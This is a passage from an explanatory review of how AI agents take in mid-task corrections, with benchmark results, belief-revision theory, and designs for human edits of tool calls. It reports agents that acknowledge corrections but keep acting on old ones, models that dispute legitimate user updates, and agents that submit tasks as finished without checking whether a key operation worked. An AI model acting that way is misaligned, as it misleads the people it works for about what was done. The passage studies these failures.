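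For comparison, the researchers also scored runs in which the agent never received the message, judging them by the final request. The table gives the success rate without the message, then with it, calculated from the benchmark's counts of successful and failed tasks.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
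| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Without the message, success rates are near zero for revisions because the opening request contains an error. If someone asks for a train to Lyon but means Marseille, an agent that books the train to Lyon has failed. Success rates are much higher for retractions because a result that meets a stricter request often meets the looser one too. A ticket with a table seat is fine for someone who no longer cares where they sit. The researchers meant every message to be necessary for the right answer, but Opus 4.5 can complete 30% of the retraction tasks without it, so many of those messages probably weren't necessary.

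Opus 4.5 ends up at almost the same success rate for all three changes, but the message raised that rate by 52 percentage points for revisions and only 21 for retractions. A high success rate on retractions is therefore weak evidence that the agent took in the correction.

The test also doesn't show how many of the failures were due to the interruption. None of the comparison runs received the complete request at the start, so we don't know how often Opus 4.5 would have succeeded without a mid-task change. Some of these web tasks may have been too hard for it anyway. The 55% for additions combines goal clarifications and constraints, so we can't tell from it how well agents handle each kind.

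The benchmark also has a version with up to three messages per task, mixing the three kinds of change. Success rises with each message for almost every model. Opus 4.5 goes from 5% with no message to 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three, while Mistral Large 3 goes from 3% to 12%, 13% and 14%. An agent cannot reliably succeed until it has received every message, because each contains something it needs, so the increase does not mean that agents benefit from frequent interruptions.

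Opus 4.5's final completion rate was 42% when the information arrived in three messages, against 52% to 55% when it arrived in one. This suggests that several corrections are harder to incorporate than one, although the messages themselves also differ. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 21.2% with two messages to 20.6% with three. The researchers attribute this drop to later updates interfering with earlier ones, but it amounts to a single task out of 165 and could easily be chance.

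The strongest model, Opus 4.5, did no worse when an addition arrived late. It completed 47% of tasks when the addition arrived a fifth of the way through the run and 57% when it arrived four fifths of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with later additions, dropping from 47% to 42%. The researchers conclude that late corrections hurt smaller models more, but this is uncertain because several rows for those models are identical in the published results, which looks like a copying error.

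### Acknowledging a change and acting on it

An agent can say it understands a correction and then carry on as before. Something similar happened in one InterruptBench task, where the agent had to compare walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh. Partway through, the user said that the trip should start from Randyland, a local art museum. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route before answering. Adaptation should therefore be judged by uptake, meaning whether the agent's later actions, and not only its words, reflect the correction.

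An earlier benchmark shows how far the two can come apart. Rana, Man and colleagues (2025), in *AgentChangeBench*, tested customer-service agents on 315 tasks in banking, retail and air travel, in which a simulated customer moves from one goal to another. The headline result is a recovery rate, but a change counts as "recovered" if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't hand the customer over to a human. It doesn't have to achieve the goal. These are the results for the newly written airline tasks:

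| Model | Changes "recovered" | Task success score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o acknowledged the most changes, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher on the tasks themselves. The success score is a weighted average that gives partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks completed. GPT-4o also wasted many tool calls in some settings. In the new retail tasks, 89% were redundant, mostly because it repeated the same lookups. All three models are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher, but any model can acknowledge a goal without achieving it.

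An agent also has to continue the work that an interruption does not affect. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), users interrupted five voice agents that were reporting results. On average, the agents returned to the unfinished report 74% of the time after a simple pause but only 49% of the time after a side question, although they had explicit instructions to resume in both cases. Someone who asks a booking agent about the weather in Lyon may therefore have to remind it to finish the booking.

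### Newer models and repeated changes

Models from 2026 handle a revised detail quite well on its own. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, took tasks with known answers and turned them into conversations that end with the original request. In some, the user reveals details gradually. In others, the user revises details or finishes a related task before switching to the real one. Each type of change happens twice. These are GPT 5.5's success rates:

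| Task | Whole request at once | Details revealed gradually | Details revised | Task switched | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99% | 96% | 97% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 76% | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Web search | 65% | 46% | 61% | 62% | 57% |
| Software repair | 86% | 80% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

GPT 5.5 scored two to four percentage points lower with revisions in three of the areas. In software repair it scored slightly higher with them, but the gain comes from only two of the 50 tasks. Switching to another task lowered its scores more than revisions did in mathematics and database queries. Some of these revisions are closer to fact corrections than to changes of goal. For example, revising a number in a mathematics problem changes the problem's conditions.

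After each turn of the mathematics conversations, the researchers also asked GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions but 82% of the time after two switches. So part of the loss after a switch comes from misidentifying the current request.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (September 2026) found much larger losses in *When Users Change Their Minds*, whose title differs from InterruptBench's by one letter. They gave eight models conversations in which the user replaces some details and withdraws some constraints. They included a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade, which avoids the problem with InterruptBench's retractions. Each model also received the final request in a single message, a comparison that InterruptBench lacks.

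The models got between 58% and 64% of the 125 tasks fully right with a single message, and between 18% and 26% in the hardest conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 18%, GPT-5.4 from 61% to 22%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 63% to 26%. Even in the easiest conversations, which had far fewer changes, every model's score dropped by between 19 and 30 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues find large losses, while Tack and colleagues find that revisions lower performance only slightly. No study has compared the two designs directly, but there are some likely reasons for the difference. The hardest conversations in Zhang and colleagues' test are long, averaging 37 turns in a calibration run, and the user changes several parts of the request. They also include withdrawn constraints, which Tack and colleagues' revisions do not. Tack and colleagues also found that GPT 5.5's mathematics score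 kept falling as they added more changes of any type.

Conversation length alone doesn't explain the loss. Zhang and colleagues also tested conversations with the same number of turns in which the user gives the final request at the start and then only confirms that nothing has changed. The average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.734 in these conversations, close to the 0.778 for a single message. It was 0.469 when the request changed along the way.

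Part of the difficulty is working out which version of the request is current. In tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the average score in conversations of medium difficulty was 0.367. It rose to 0.467 when the software gave the agent a list of current requirements kept by a separate model, and to 0.549 when the list was perfectly accurate. That is still far below the 0.778 it scored when it received the whole request in one message. Something else in the conversation must account for the remaining difference, perhaps the outdated requests or the agent's own earlier conclusions from them. Tack and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT 5.5 on database queries. After two changes of task, restating the full request at every turn raised its score from 65% to 75%, but it scored 80% when it received the request in one message.

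This suggests repeating the whole request after several changes instead of sending only the latest change. Zhang and colleagues found the benefit by accident in a simulated environment where Qwen3.5-122B handled deliveries and travel bookings. In their original setup, the simulated user summarized the final request at the end, and the changes caused no measurable loss in partial credit. Without the summary, partial credit fell by 0.103. For a short task, starting a new session with the complete request may work even better because the old versions are no longer in the context, but the agent would also lose everything else it had learned in the session.

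## What has to change when an agent is told it has a fact wrong?

When an agent learns that one of its facts is wrong, it should reconsider every conclusion that depended on that fact and leave the others alone. Suppose the booking agent believed that the 6:10 train runs, and concluded from this that the person would arrive at 8:20 and needed a taxi at 5:30. If the train doesn't run, the arrival time and the taxi are wrong too. The agent should keep its belief that the hotel serves breakfast, because that doesn't depend on the train.

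In the decision model, correcting a fact changes the probabilities, and the agent recalculates its next choice. A real agent halfway through a task has already written conclusions into its context and acted on some of them. It may change too little, booking a later train but leaving the taxi booked for 5:30, or change too much, needlessly repeating its hotel search.

Correcting one fact can require an agent to change other beliefs that the correction doesn't mention, and the agent has to use what it already believes to work out which ones. *Generalized Update* (Boutilier, 1995) describes someone who believes that her book and glasses are on the patio. If she learns that the book is indoors, she should conclude that the glasses are indoors too, because she is confident that she left them together.

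*Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) takes from the logician Rohit Parikh a formal version of the requirement to leave other beliefs alone. If someone's beliefs divide into two parts that share no vocabulary, new information about one part should not affect the other.

### Wrong all along, or no longer true

Suppose the agent has filed expense claims for the person's last twelve trips on the 6:10, at 40 euros each. The person then writes, "the 6:10 costs 45 euros". If the fare was 45 euros all along, every claim is 5 euros short, and the agent should correct all twelve. If the operator raised the fare this morning, the claims are right, and changing them would charge the employer 60 euros that the person never spent. In both cases the agent should use 45 euros for the next trip, so its next booking won't show how it understood the message.

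*On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) calls these two kinds of change *revision*, which takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, and *update*, which brings beliefs into line with a world that has changed. Its example of an update is a database command to increase an employee's salary by 5%, which doesn't imply that the old salary was wrong.

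Their best-known example, which Aravanis works through, shows that the two need different reasoning. Someone looks into a dim room and sees that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. They then learn that the book is not on the table, either because a friend with a better view tells them or because a robot has just followed an order to put the book on the floor if it was on the table.

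| Situation at the start | A friend reports that the book isn't there (revision) | The robot has carried out its order (update) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the book was on the table | Ruled out | The table is now empty |
| Only the magazine was on the table | Still possible | The magazine is still there |
| Conclusion | The magazine is on the table | The magazine may or may not be on the table |

Revision discards the possibilities that conflict with new information, while update keeps every possibility and works out what each would have become. If we applied the standard rules for revision to the robot's action, we would conclude that the magazine is on the table, even though nobody has touched it and it may have been on the floor all along. Katsuno and Mendelzon wrote separate rules for update to avoid this. Aravanis proves that some methods that obey those rules still give the wrong answer,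 and that adding Parikh's principle excludes those methods.

Real corrections often call for both. In another of Boutilier's examples, a warehouse agent has read a forecast of snow and expects the day's trucks to be late, but one arrives on time. The arrival is a change in the world, but it also suggests that the snow never fell, in which case the agent should stop expecting the other trucks to be late. An agent that follows only the rules for pure updates can't reach that conclusion, because those rules don't let an observation change beliefs about what was true earlier.

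Similarly, "The 6:10 no longer runs" describes a change to the booking agent, but if the operator withdrew the train a month ago, the agent's timetable is at least a month old, and the agent needs to check the other departures too. A person can remove much of the ambiguity by adding a date. If they say "The 6:10 has cost 45 euros since Monday", the agent knows which claims to recheck.

### Keeping track of what rests on what

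To correct its conclusions, an agent has to know which of them depended on the mistaken fact. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that records this by storing each belief with its justifications, which list the beliefs that support it. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" if none does. A justification can also depend on the absence of a belief, so the program can assume, for example, that a train in the timetable is running unless there is news of a cancellation.

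This is how such a program might handle the trip:

| Belief | Justification | After news that the operator has withdrawn the 6:10 |
|---|---|---|
| The 6:10 runs | It is in the timetable, and there is no news of its withdrawal | Out |
| The person can arrive at 8:20 | The 6:10 runs | Out |
| The person needs a taxi at 5:30 | The 6:10 runs | Out |
| The person can get to a 10:00 meeting | They can arrive at 8:20, or they can take the 7:30 and arrive at 9:40 | In, because of the 7:30 |
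| The hotel serves breakfast | The hotel's website lists it | In |

The program keeps the "out" beliefs, so if the operator reinstates the train, it can restore the arrival time and the taxi without working them out again. If two beliefs contradict each other, the program follows their justifications back to the assumptions behind them and withdraws one. This only works if the system records a justification for every step of its reasoning. The record covers only beliefs, so it would show that the taxi is unnecessary, but something else would have to cancel the taxi.

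Language models keep no such record. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) notes that a typical agent has only its context, from which the model infers the current situation at each step. After a correction, the old timetable, the 8:20 arrival and the plan for the taxi are still in that text, and nothing marks them as out of date. A capable model can still work out what depended on what by reading the text, but it has to do this again at every step where an outdated line might matter.

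### Changing a problem while a model is solving it

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested how well reasoning models revise a chain of conclusions. These models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They solved mathematics and programming problems without tools, so they were not agents, but an agent's model has to do the same kind of rethinking between tool calls.

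In one of the school problems, ten students from each of four grades try an escape room, eight at a time, and each group takes 45 minutes. That makes 40 students, five groups and 225 minutes. The researchers altered the problem to twelve students per grade and six at a time, which makes 48 students, eight groups and 360 minutes. The model starts on the altered version, and partway through its work the software stops it, inserts an update with the original numbers and lets it continue. The model then has to recalculate the number of students, the number of groups and the total time, but the four grades and the 45 minutes stay the same.

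Wu and colleagues interrupted each model at five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through the reasoning it had produced without interruption. When they showed models only the altered problems, without the update, the models almost never gave the original answers, so a right answer after an update is good evidence that the model used it. In many of InterruptBench's retraction tasks, a right answer is not good evidence that the model used the update.

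Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. The main cause was what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model questions whether the update is right and continues its earlier reasoning. In one programming problem, the update corrected the minimum score a jury awards from 0 to 1. The model read the update, reread the original statement, which gave 0, and went back and forth between the two. This happened even though the system prompt had told the models to expect and use updates.

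Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors at the 30% point to self-doubt. GPT-5 classified the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' in 88% of a sample of 50. The problem was more common in mathematics than in programming, and GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three main models, showed very little of it.

The researchers wrapped the update in a short passage, phrased as the model's own thoughts, which stated that the model had received an update, had verified that the user sent it, and now needed to change its reasoning. This prompt guidance eliminated the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming, although Qwen3-8B still struggled with the programming problems. A paraphrase of the guidance worked about as well. Correcting a model partway also usually took less additional reasoning than starting again.

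The 60% figure probably overstates what a user of an agent would see. The main experiment put the update in the middle of the model's own reasoning, where a user wouldn't normally speak. When the researchers sent it as an ordinary user message, as most agent software does, the models did better than with the bare update and slightly worse than with the guidance. The main results also come from fairly small open-weight models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, because the companies behind the leading models don't let outsiders edit the models' reasoning.

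Not all of the updates correct facts. One changes the goal from finding the smallest possible perimeter of a triangle to finding the largest. The guidance also tells the model that someone has verified the update, so it would presumably make a false update more persuasive too.

### Does the belief change?

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model rejected a correction or accepted it but failed to follow it through. Wang and colleagues measured the two separately. Their agents carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated home, and sometimes overlook what they have just seen. One agent saw a knife on a countertop and then reasoned that it still needed to find a knife. The researchers collected 100 such cases from two agents, one trained on expert demonstrations and the other by reinforcement learning.

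To find out what an agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether the key is in the box, and compared the scores that the model gave to the two answers:

*A* = *y* × [(yes − no, with the history) − (yes − no, without the history)]

The second difference removes any general leaning towards one answer. The factor *y* is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no, so *A* is positive when the belief is right. Suppose the key is in the box, and the model scores "yes" at 2 and "no" at 5 after reading the history, but scores both at 3 without it. Then *A* is −3, so the agent's belief is wrong. In a separate check on 100 cases, these answers matched what the agents later wrote in their reasoning more than 90% of the time.

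Wang and colleagues asked the question at three moments. Before the agents acted, *A* was close to zero, so they had no firm view. After acting but before seeing the result, they held a strong but wrong belief. Seeing the result raised *A* slightly, but it stayed negative. The agents seem to have formed an expectation about what their action would do and kept to it, which the researchers call belief inertia.

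The researchers then added a description of the true state of the home to the history, as a person might when correcting a fact. *A* became positive for both agents, and they completed markedly more of the tasks. The agents could evidently act on the right belief once they had it. The length of the history doesn't explain why they lacked it, because the inertia remained in 95% of cases when the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, which still included the overlooked observation.

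The size of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary corrections. Wang and colleagues chose cases where the agent had already gone wrong, and a description of the true state may have contained more information than the observation the agent had overlooked.

The two studies seem to conflict, since a plain statement of the truth corrected the household agents, but the reasoning models often disputed updates to their mathematics problems. One likely reason is that the statement about the home agreed with what the agent had just observed, whereas the updates contradicted a problem statement that was still in the context. No experiment has varied that factor alone, so this is an inference. If it is right, it would help to name the outdated source when correcting a fact, for example by writing "the timetable you downloaded is from last year; the 6:10 no longer runs".

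Wang and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no outside correction. At each step, the agent writes down what it expected to see, compares this with what it saw, and rewrites a short summary of its beliefs. With a small model trained by reinforcement learning, success on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 70.8% to 79.1%. With DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that received only the instructions, it rose from 47.6% to 49.8%. The summary replaces the raw history, so an outdated conclusion can drop out of the text. Unlike Doyle's program, the summary doesn't record why the agent holds each belief, so an agent that overlooks a dependency while rewriting it has no record to check.

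### Whole tasks with a correction on the way

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested corrections in complete agent tasks. Fifteen open-weight models each attempted 24 invented tasks, such as booking travel, matching invoices and repairing software. The benchmark includes a condition with ambiguous tool replies, as well as two versions of every task. The agent has the final information from the start in one version, while in the other it starts with an earlier version of one item and receives an explicit correction when it first uses that item.

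One task is to book a train and a hotel for a conference. In the corrected version, the instructions give a conference date that is a day too late. The first time the agent searches for or books anything, the result includes a notice with the right date. Both versions have the same requirements and scoring, and the researchers made sure that a solution based on the old information fails. In most tasks, the tool that delivers the notice also returns the old content, so the agent has to read the source again to get the current version.

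The table shows how many of the 24 tasks the four strongest models completed in each version, with the other eleven models combined.

| Model | Final information from the start | Corrected on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 22 | 20 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 | 18 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 17 | 14 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 17 | 12 |
| Other eleven models | 51 of 264 | 33 of 264 |
| All fifteen | 129 of 360 | 97 of 360 |

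Of the 360 pairs of runs, 52 went from success to failure with the correction and 20 went from failure to success. The success rate fell from 35.8% to 26.9%, a net loss of 8.9 percentage points. This average includes many pairs in which the model failed the task even with the final information, so the correction could not make the result worse. The net loss of 32 successes is about a quarter of the original 129.

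A fair coin tossed 72 times would land as unevenly as 52 to 20 less than once in a thousand tries, but comparing the 72 pairs that changed to coin tosses can overstate the evidence that the correction did harm. The pairs are not independent, because all fifteen models attempted the same 24 tasks. If the notice in one task is hard to understand, seven models may fail that task together, and their failures would be closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

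The results do cluster in this way. Two finance tasks and one inquiry task account for 19 of the 52 losses and none of the gains. Without those three tasks, the remaining 315 pairs include 33 losses and 20 gains, and the net loss drops to 4.1 points. Leaving out the worst tasks after seeing the results biases the estimate toward a smaller loss, but it shows how much of the original net loss comes from a few tasks.

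Chance also affects the results, because each model attempted each version only once. Eight runs were accidentally repeated with the same settings on machines with different graphics drivers. In five of them, the two attempts differed in score or in whether the agent reached the correction. Zhu and colleagues therefore report the counts without a significance test. Eleven of the fifteen models did worse with the correction and only two did better, so the correction probably does some harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

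The benchmark mixes fact corrections with other kinds of notices. Some notices correct an error, such as a colleague's wrong calendar entry, while others announce a change, such as a new expense limit, which works more like a constraint. Most notices arrive before the agent has done anything it would need to undo.

The three software tasks are an exception, because the correction comes after the agent has begun to edit the code. Seven pairs went from failure to success and only one went the other way, though one might expect these tasks to go worst. Perhaps the notice led agents to reread the instructions and catch other mistakes, but eight pairs are too few to tell. Even in these tasks, the scoring applies the final information to everything the agent submits. An agent that took every correction to mean it had been wrong all along would therefore lose no points here, but it would wrongly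 reopen all twelve expense claims after a fare increase.

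## What does an agent learn when a person edits its next action?

A person who changes a pending purchase from the 6:10 train to the 9:00 has corrected one tool call. What the agent learns depends on what the harness then adds to its context. Some harnesses add a note that a person replaced the call, while others run the new version without noting the change. In either case, the agent doesn't learn why the person made the change unless the person gives a reason and the harness includes it.

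### Approving, rejecting and rewriting

LangChain's *human in the loop*, a guide to a toolkit for building agents, lists four ways for a person to answer when the harness pauses before a tool call. They can approve the call, edit it, reject it with feedback, or "respond" by supplying the result the tool would have returned. LangChain warns against using "respond" to refuse an action, because the harness treats the person's words as a successful result. If someone answered a call to buy a ticket with "not this one", the agent might conclude that it had bought the ticket.

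In Anthropic's developer kit, a person can also refuse a tool call and suggest something else. In the guide's example, Claude proposes deleting some files, and the user asks it to compress them into an archive instead. Claude then has to write the new call itself, so its context contains both the request and an action that matches it, whereas after an edit the context may contain neither.

The developer decides which calls pause for approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that sorts actions by whether they are reversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does, while a language model judges doubtful cases such as clicking a button. At these pauses, the person can only approve or refuse. Four of the 12 people in a user study asked for a third option, and six thought the system didn't need approval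 to add an item to a shopping cart.

### What the agent reads after an edit

Anthropic's guide recommends silent edits, which are hidden from Claude, for cleaning up inputs and restricting access. Its sample code redirects shell commands from the folder /tmp to /tmp/sandbox but doesn't change Claude's other tools. If Claude created a file in /tmp with a shell command and then tried to open it with its file-reading tool, the tool would look in the original folder and not find the file.

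*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a different kind of silent edit, called Modify, in which a policy engine rewrites the agent's proposed action and returns it "as if it had been the original". In Tallam's example, the engine replaces a sensitive identifier with a harmless token, and the agent uses the token in its later reasoning. This works well when the agent doesn't need the original value. A harness could treat a person's edits the same way.

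The table shows what the booking agent would read under each design. The last column is an inference from what the context contains, not an experimental result.

| What the harness does | What the agent reads | What may go wrong next |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the edited call without comment | Its request for the 6:10, then a confirmation for the 9:00 | It treats the 9:00 as a booking error and tries to buy the 6:10 again |
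| Presents the edited call as the agent's own | Its reasons for choosing the 6:10, then its apparent request for the 9:00 | It takes the 9:00 for its own mistake, or picks the 6:10 again next week |
| Adds a note that a person replaced the call | Its request for the 6:10, the note and the confirmation | It guesses the wrong reason |
| Adds a note with the person's reason | The same, with the reason | It applies the reason too widely or too narrowly |

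Editing an agent's action without explaining why leaves the cause of the mistake in place. The context still contains the agent's conclusion that the 6:10 is the better choice, so the agent may well choose it again next week.

The agent may even repeat the original call straight away, which could mean buying two tickets if the tool makes purchases. Two LangChain users reported such repeats on GitHub. lesong36 did so in *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision*, and hopegood describes editing a tool's inputs and then seeing the model call the tool again with the old ones. We can't tell from two reports how often this happens, but LangChain's guide similarly warns that large edits may lead the model to run a tool several times or take unexpected actions.

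zhangzhefang-github (2025), in *fix(langchain_v1): ensure HITL middleware edits persist correctly*, proposed a remedy for both reports that combined changes to the stored conversation with guidance for the model. By default, LangChain now puts a note before the result of an edited call, telling the model that a human reviewer replaced it. Developers can reword the note or turn it off. The default note should make an immediate repeat less likely, but the agent still has to guess the reason for the edit.

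### Possible reasons for an unexplained edit

Suppose the agent knows that the person replaced the 6:10 train with the 9:00 but not why. The edit could be explained by a goal, a constraint, a fact, or a slip in which the agent entered a different train from the one it intended to book. Each explanation gives the agent different expectations and a different place to look for evidence.

| Reason for the edit | How the person would probably react to other early trains | Where the agent could look |
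|---|---|---|
| Goal: they value sleep | Accept one if it saves enough money | Earlier remarks about tiredness or cost |
| Constraint: nothing before 7:00 | Refuse them all, whatever the fare | A travel policy |
| Fact: the 6:10 no longer runs | Accept them as before | The current timetable |
| Slip: the agent entered the wrong train | Accept them as before | Its own plan, which would name the 9:00 |

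In the running example, the agent chose the 6:10 on purpose because it was cheaper, so the agent can rule out a slip. A slip would be a good explanation for the edit if the agent's plan gave the date as 12 May and its call gave 21 May. In that case, the agent should learn nothing about the person's preferences from the edit.

The replacement is evidence too. Suppose there is also a 7:30 train for 50 euros. A person who only wanted to avoid a withdrawn train, or to obey a rule about departures before 7:00, could have taken the 7:30 and saved 20 euros. Say the agent starts out thinking that the goal, the constraint and the fact are equally likely. It expects someone who values sleep to pick the 9:00 80% of the time, and someone with either of the other reasons to pick it 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person values sleep is then

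0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 2/3

This calculation assumes that the person knew about the 7:30. An approval screen may show only the pending call, and someone who types "9:00" may not have looked at the other trains. If they didn't know about the 7:30, the agent would learn almost nothing from the edit about which reason was right, and the probability would stay near one third. Robots that infer preferences from a push on the arm face a similar problem, but a booking agent can ask. A question such as "Should I avoid early trains, or just this one?" would distinguish the first two reasons from the last two.

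### Editing a plan, and keeping the reason

A person can also edit the plan before the agent has written any calls. In Magentic-UI, the plan is a list of steps in ordinary language, which the person can rewrite or comment on. The system then produces an updated plan, and the person can check whether it reflects what they meant. This repeats until they accept the plan, and the agent then works from it.

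Seven of the 12 people in Mozannar and colleagues' study edited plans before the work began, usually to add their own preferences. Ten changed something while the agent was working, with mixed success. Four said the agent followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had not taken in their changes, and one of these three complained that it had "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Evidently, an agent can be shown an edit and still not take it in, although the study used models from early 2025.

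The researchers also measured the value of human help by having a language model play the user on 162 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants. Agents running on GPT-4o completed 30.3% of the tasks alone, 42.6% when the simulated user was the stronger o4-mini, and 51.9% when it was GPT-4o with extra information about each task, including a plan written by a person.

These gains don't measure what plan edits achieve, because the simulated user commented on plans, helped when the agents got stuck, and supplied an answer if they didn't produce one. The user with extra information gave the final answer in 18% of tasks, so those answers could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. It also sometimes revealed the correct answer by accident.

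*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that shows a coding agent's proposed emails, plans and code changes in a browser, where a person can edit them, delete parts or ask for a rewrite. If the person gives a reason for an edit or deletion, the system saves the reason in a memory file that the agent uses in later runs.

In one demonstration, Claude Code drafted a formal reply to an email. The user selected a paragraph and asked for a lighter style with emoji, and the agent used that style in its reply to the next email without being asked again. In another demonstration, the user edited a plan for training an image classifier, adding a requirement that the agent save its progress every ten rounds. The agent followed it.

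Zhuang and colleagues present three such demonstrations and no controlled study, so we don't know how often the memory helps or how an agent would respond to the same edits without reasons. The email user also stated the preference in words, so the correction was at least partly a goal clarification. The demonstration therefore shows that an agent can reuse a stated reason, but not that it can infer one from an edit.

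### When another model makes the edits

A second model can edit far more steps than a person would, which makes it easier to measure how an agent continues after text it didn't write. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained such an editor for EditAct, a method they describe in *Agent-Editing World Model*. Before each step runs, the editor predicts whether it will move the task forward, explore a useful possibility, or lead nowhere. If it predicts that the step will lead nowhere, it rewrites the agent's reasoning and action. The harness runs the new action, and the rewritten text appears in the agent's history as though the agent had written it.

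Across six benchmarks in web research, terminal work and software engineering, EditAct raised the average score from 28.5 to 41.8 for Qwen3.5-4B, from 34.5 to 44.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 42.2 to 48.8 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Some of the gain comes from a better model doing part of the work, since the editor is a specially trained version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With the stronger Qwen3.5-Plus, the gains on terminal and software tasks were small.

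The comparison closest to a person's edit is one in which the editor changes only the action. Sun and colleagues tried several such variants with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, averaging three runs on each benchmark:

| What the editor does | Web research (BrowseComp) | Terminal work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | Building software (Doc2Repo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.9 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| Gives the agent a hint | 41.8 | 39.3 | 43.2 |
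| Rewrites only the action | 45.8 | 39.7 | 45.9 |
| Rewrites only the reasoning | 41.8 | 40.8 | 46.9 |
| Rewrites both | 48.1 | 48.3 | 48.9 |

Changing only the action produced between a quarter and two thirds of the gain from changing both the action and the reasoning. This fits the idea that an action edit leaves the cause of the mistake in place, because the agent's old reasoning stays in its history and can mislead it again. Differences of a point or two in the table could be due to chance.

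None of the variants adds a note explaining that a person changed the action and why, so the table doesn't show how well an explained edit would work. The results therefore don't mean that a harness should disguise people's edits as the agent's own thoughts. Rewriting an agent's reasoning can also make it perform worse. When Sun and colleagues used an untrained copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the editor, the score on terminal work fell from 37.1 to 30.7.

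During these runs, the edits changed only the agent's context. To make the improvement last without the editor, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on successful runs that included edits. Working alone afterwards, it scored 2.2 to 2.6 points higher on the three benchmarks than a copy trained on its own successful runs. An agent can therefore retain what it learns from edits, but here that took further training on many edited runs.

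### When the action has already begun

An edit works only before the call takes effect. Tallam describes a commit point, the last moment when the harness can block an action without having to make up for it. After that, the person needs a second action, such as a refund.

Some business software prepares for this by pairing each step with another that reverses it, an arrangement called a saga. Tallam proposes that agents' harnesses do the same, but some actions can't be fully reversed. Nobody can unsend an email, and a refund may cover only part of a fare. In Tallam's design, the harness therefore sorts actions in advance by how reversible they are and requires explicit authorization for irreversible ones.

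A person who presses stop while the purchase call is running may not know whether they were in time, because the ticket may exist even though no confirmation arrived. AGIBenchmark tests agents in a similar position, though no person cancels anything. In 12 tasks involving bookings, refunds, invoices and similar operations, the first attempt at the main operation returns an unclear status such as "pending". The operation has taken effect in one version but not in the other. The agent gets the same reply in both, but it can find out what happened, for instance by listing the traveller's bookings.

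Zhu and colleagues ran each of their 15 open-weight models once on each version:

| Condition | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| Normal reply | 70 of 180 |
| Unclear reply, operation had taken effect | 67 of 180 |
| Unclear reply, operation had not taken effect | 14 of 180 |

The unclear reply made little difference when the operation had worked, because an agent that ignored the uncertainty could still get the right result. When the operation had failed, the agent had to notice and try again. Even the two strongest models did worse with an unclear reply. With a normal reply, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B each succeeded on 11 of 12 tasks. With an unclear one, Gemma succeeded in 12 of 24 runs and Qwen in 11 of 24.

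The agents received the unclear reply in 310 runs. In 235 of these, they neither successfully checked whether the operation had worked nor successfully retried a related one, and in 214 of those 235 they submitted the work as finished. Among the 235 runs, agents completed the task in 52 of the 119 where the operation had taken effect and in none of the 116 where it had not. Zhu and colleagues made these breakdowns after collecting the data, and the runs where agents did check may differ in other ways, so the figures don't show how much checking would have helped.

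Repeating the operation without checking has the opposite risk of producing a second ticket or refund. So after a late cancellation, "check whether the 6:10 ticket went through before you book anything" is a safer message than "book the 9:00 instead".

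## How far should one correction reach beyond the case that prompted it?

When a person swaps the 6:10 train for the 9:00, they may want only that ticket changed, or they may want the agent to avoid early trains from now on. A correction's reach is the set of other decisions it changes. If the agent gives a correction too little reach, it will repeat the mistake, and if it gives too much, it will change decisions that were fine. People often don't say how far a correction should reach, so the agent has to infer it from the wording and the situation.

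### Instructions and descriptions

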